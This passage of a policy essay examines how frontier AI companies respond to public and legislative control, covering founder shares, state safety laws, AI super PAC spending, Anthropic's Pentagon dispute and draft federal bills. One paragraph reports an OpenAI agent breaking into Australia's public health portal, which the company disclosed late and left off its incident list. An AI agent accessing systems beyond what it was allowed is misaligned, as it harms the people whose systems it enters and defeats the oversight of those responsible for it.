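Those decisions came before the founders had their special share, so they don't show that Anthropic needed it. Founder control also protects founders who are less careful. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, shareholder activists had tried to raise those issues at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had pushed back. Some of Meta's investors wanted more caution, but the founder's votes let him ignore them.

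An AI company still faces commercial pressure when its board is protected from shareholders' votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company has to earn that money, and its employees would lose wealth if the share price fell.

Critics object that the structures only move power from investors to another small group. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the initial trustees, and the trustees pick their own successors, much as OpenAI's board members would have under Musk's 2017 plan. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could damage its owner, Unilever, which had no easy way to remove the board. A board that nobody can remove is protected from people with legitimate complaints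 as well as from greedy investors.

The filing calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but they have worked together for years, and some have known one another for more than a decade. People that close are likely to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is a weak check on those mistakes. OpenAI's safety committee and METR's evaluators are more useful for catching shared mistakes because they include people who don't work for the company's leader.

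None of this proves that the founders distrust the public. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Founders also like to keep control when human extinction isn't a concern. Anthropic's structure shuts out shareholders, and giving them more power would not have been democratic because they vote according to how much stock they own.

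No frontier AI company gives the public binding power over what it builds or releases. Anthropic says it exists for the long-term benefit of humanity, but most people can't hold it to that. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and in a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. California's attorney general is the closest thing the public has to a representative with real power, because voters elect him and he can enforce the conditions placed on OpenAI. But under those conditions, a committee at OpenAI decides whether to halt a release, and people outside California can't vote in the attorney general's election.

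Giving the public a say wouldn't require a new structure. One of the trust's five seats was empty when Anthropic filed for its listing, and a citizens' assembly could have chosen someone to fill it. If the trustees decide by majority, that person would have had one vote in five on who holds most of the board's seats. Arnstein would probably have called this placation, since the other four trustees could outvote them. If the public's trustees held three of the five seats, they could choose directors themselves, subject to the employees' vote on the designated seat.

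## How do AI companies act when lawmakers and voters try to decide?

Voters without a seat on an AI company's board can still bind the company through the laws their representatives pass. Most heads of the frontier AI companies say they want some regulation, but they give up nothing by saying so. Since 2024, American lawmakers have proposed specific bills, which the companies and their backers have had to support, fight or try to replace.

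### Three state laws

Congress has mostly left regulating frontier AI to the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe what the three main state laws require of large developers.

| Law | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
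| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

SB 53 is the weaker successor to SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further before he signed it in September 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes.

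Anthropic endorsed the bill. A week after lawmakers narrowed it to large AI programs, Amodei told KQED that it balanced safety and progress. Business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also opposed it, arguing that America leads best with "clear, nationwide rules".

The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 made law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily promised to do. A company that was keeping those promises would have had little new work, but would have lost the freedom to stop. Anthropic's support was therefore sincere but required little extra work, and OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain by the burden of complying.

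OpenAI was friendlier to the RAISE Act. When New York's governor signed a narrowed version in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it but still asked for a federal law. Illinois went further than either state by requiring outside audits. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the bill passed "with broad support in the legislature". Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and complained that many people in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

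Reporting deadlines matter because companies have been slow to admit failures without them. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how one of OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It then left the break-in off a list of incidents it published with its proposal for how companies should report them.

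### Money for and against one legislator

Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. His primary became the most expensive fight over AI in that year's elections. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

Two rival networks of AI super PACs were active. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated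 group in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic said the second gift could not be used to influence the election of a candidate, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district would have elected someone who favoured regulation either way. Some of the attacks on Bores concerned his former job at Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. This is only weak evidence of contempt for voters. A group that trusted voters to agree with it about the RAISE Act would presumably have talked about the act, but political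 advertisers of every kind choose whatever works.

The two networks behaved differently after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records up to late October and found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which is a sensible way to win future legislators' gratitude but does little to persuade anyone else. The group also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules (findings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

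The money achieved less than its donors hoped. In October, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries put into competitive races backed losers. But Republicans did badly in general, and Democrats took control of Congress, so it's hard to say how many of these candidates lost because of AI.

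The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the election, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. That objection applies to both sides. Anthropic's money supports rules that most Americans say they want, but it also gives the company far more influence than any voter has over who writes those rules.

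### Anthropic against the Defense Department

A company can support regulation and still refuse a government demand, as Anthropic did in early 2026. Claude was already running on the US Defense Department's classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

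Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them. Amodei refused, arguing that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI that can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a picture of anyone's life. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

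OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It accepted lawful use as the general standard but said the contract protected similar limits. After criticism, it added more explicit language on domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public criticism of the government. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

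The department argued on democratic grounds that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, while nobody elected Amodei. If a missile manufacturer could forbid particular wars, its shareholders would control defence policy. Anthropic's defenders could answer that any supplier may decline to sell something, and that the government could still buy from another company. This reply gets weaker as the number of suppliers shrinks. With three or four companies making the best models, it would work much like a veto if all of them refused.

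But Anthropic's surveillance limit protected the public from its own government. Congress had never voted to let the military use AI to watch Americans in bulk, and had not yet considered what AI makes possible under older laws. A company that deferred completely to the government would have done whatever the executive branch asked, including things most voters might reject if asked. Anthropic did rather well here at respecting democracy if that means concern for citizens' rights, but failed if it means willingness to obey officials.

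Neither result shows that Anthropic trusts the public to decide. It chose the two limits without consulting anyone outside the company, and could drop them the same way. Congress should probably set them, because a law against both uses would bind OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon at once.

### One rulebook for the whole country

Companies that object to state laws usually ask for a national law instead. Such a law could replace the states' rules with one good set, or it could block them without replacing them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, with no federal safety rules to replace it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

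The main federal bill now is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would override state laws on frontier AI, including the three above, but would require licensed outside evaluators to assess the companies for catastrophic risk.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It, too, would override the state laws and rely on outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would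 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

If an evaluator concluded that a new model could help someone make such a weapon, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to build its own case and take it to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigned for SB 53, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

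Hashim also criticises the draft for limiting who could tighten the rules later. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, and Amodei himself had told Dwarkesh Patel that the legislative process is slow. Without licences, evaluators would compete to offer what Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, calls "the least bothersome audits available". Hashim does think the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

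This is very different from Amodei's position in June, when he wanted governments to be able to block dangerous systems. Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because the executive branch had just tried to punish it. The government had also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and later lifted them (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). But a law could let officials stop a model for 30 days and make them defend the decision in court afterwards. That would guard against a vindictive president without leaving a dangerous model in use during the court case.

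Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see become law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulating a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for, so leaving the stronger ideas out matters. In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and that he had not read the draft himself (*Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, EconoTimes, 2026). If so, the draft is better evidence of what a company's lobbyists ask for when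 its leader isn't supervising them than of what Amodei himself believes.

Lawmakers often ask companies for draft language, and Congress could have rewritten every line of Anthropic's draft. But the public learned what Anthropic was asking for only because someone leaked it, and the company promised changes within days of the criticism. If Anthropic had published the draft first, people could have objected before it reached Congress.

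### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks each company to do four things:

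1. Adopt internal controls over its models, including during training.
2. Put a team in charge of preventing its AI from breaking into other people's systems.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have a committee of its own board review the auditors' reports.

The company therefore pays the auditor, and its directors read the results. At Meta and xAI, those directors depend on Zuckerberg and Musk for their seats. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores the agreement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee the whole enterprise. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of consequences for companies that break it but didn't say what those would be.

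The agreement does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The audits could also produce information that a later law could require companies to disclose. For now, a company could fail its audit, tell only its board and release the model anyway without breaking any legally enforceable term of the agreement.

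OpenAI, Anthropic and Google modelled their planned industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, while nobody would supervise the AI companies' body.

The companies made their other choices partly under government pressure. Weeks before the signing, Trump had threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the companies. A chief executive who wanted to slow down and submit to stricter rules would have had to defy the elected president.

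### What voters want, and what they did

Trump's threat also put him at odds with most Americans, if the polls are right. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so the government could put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

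The wording matters in both polls. The *Journal*'s question, as Austin describes it, joined AI development to data centres, so someone who only wanted to stop construction near their home could have said yes. It also included a good reason for the pause and none against it. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, which makes the 86 percent more impressive, but it didn't specify how much development would slow or who would set the standards. Neither poll covered whether people would still want a pause if China kept going. The polls do show that the voluntary commitment, with its company-paid auditors, falls well short of what most people say they want.

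On 3 November 2026, people in ten states also voted directly on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. According to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), anger about data centres also helped Democrats win congressional races.

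These votes gave residents something much closer to binding power than any of the companies' own consultations did, on a subject they know first-hand. But each vote applies only locally, so a company that loses in one county can build in the next. A resident who votes to protect the local water supply also hasn't given an opinion on superintelligence. If enough places refused, the votes would still slow AI down, but for reasons that have little to do with whether it is safe.

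### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the list of traits is so broad that the bill would criminalise AI people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

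Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg have all argued against stopping or delaying AI development, so they are unlikely to support the full bill. The narrower ban is closer to Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. Anthropic's response to a bill that set the limit lower than Amodei likes would test his position much better than anything he has had to decide so far.

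### Innocent reasons to oppose a law

A company can oppose a bill without distrusting the public. The bill may be badly written, conflict with other laws, or give foreign rivals an advantage. Each reason helps predict what the company will do next.

| Reason given | What a company that means it would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafting | Propose specific changes, then support the bill if lawmakers make them | Opposing the amended bill for a new reason |
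| Conflicting state rules | Support a federal law at least as strict as the state laws | Asking Congress to cancel state laws and put little in their place |
| Foreign competition | Accept rules that barely slow it down, and stricter ones if rivals are bound too | Fighting rules that only require it to publish information |

Anthropic has a fairly good record on the drafting of legislation. In 2024 it asked for changes to California's SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the amended version.

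The laws passed so far conflict less than the complaint about conflicting rules suggests. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. Laws from fifty states could conflict more in future. But the FRONTIER Act would prevent that while keeping licensed evaluators, so a company that wanted only consistent rules would have no reason to circulate a weaker proposal.

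Competition with China is a serious argument against a pause that binds only Americans. It is a much weaker argument against SB 53, because publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents take hardly any time away from building models.

Failing these tests would not prove that a company distrusts the public, because the company may just want to make money. Leading the Future's biggest donors have invested in AI and would benefit from lighter rules even if they trusted voters' judgement. Anthropic's draft points to another motive, distrust of whoever holds office. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against it more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. A voter who dislikes the president could share that distrust.

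To separate distrust of the public from concern about money, lawmakers would have to offer companies a choice in which avoiding public control costs more. One bill might create an expert regulator with expensive licences and long inspections. Another might impose lighter duties but let a citizens' assembly veto the most dangerous projects. A company worried about money would prefer the second, unless it expected the assembly to veto its own projects. A company that accepted the heavy costs of the first to avoid the second would show that it cares who decides. No legislature has offered that choice. The bills proposed so far would mostly add rules set by officials, so companies' responses to them are little guide to how they would treat a decision by the public.
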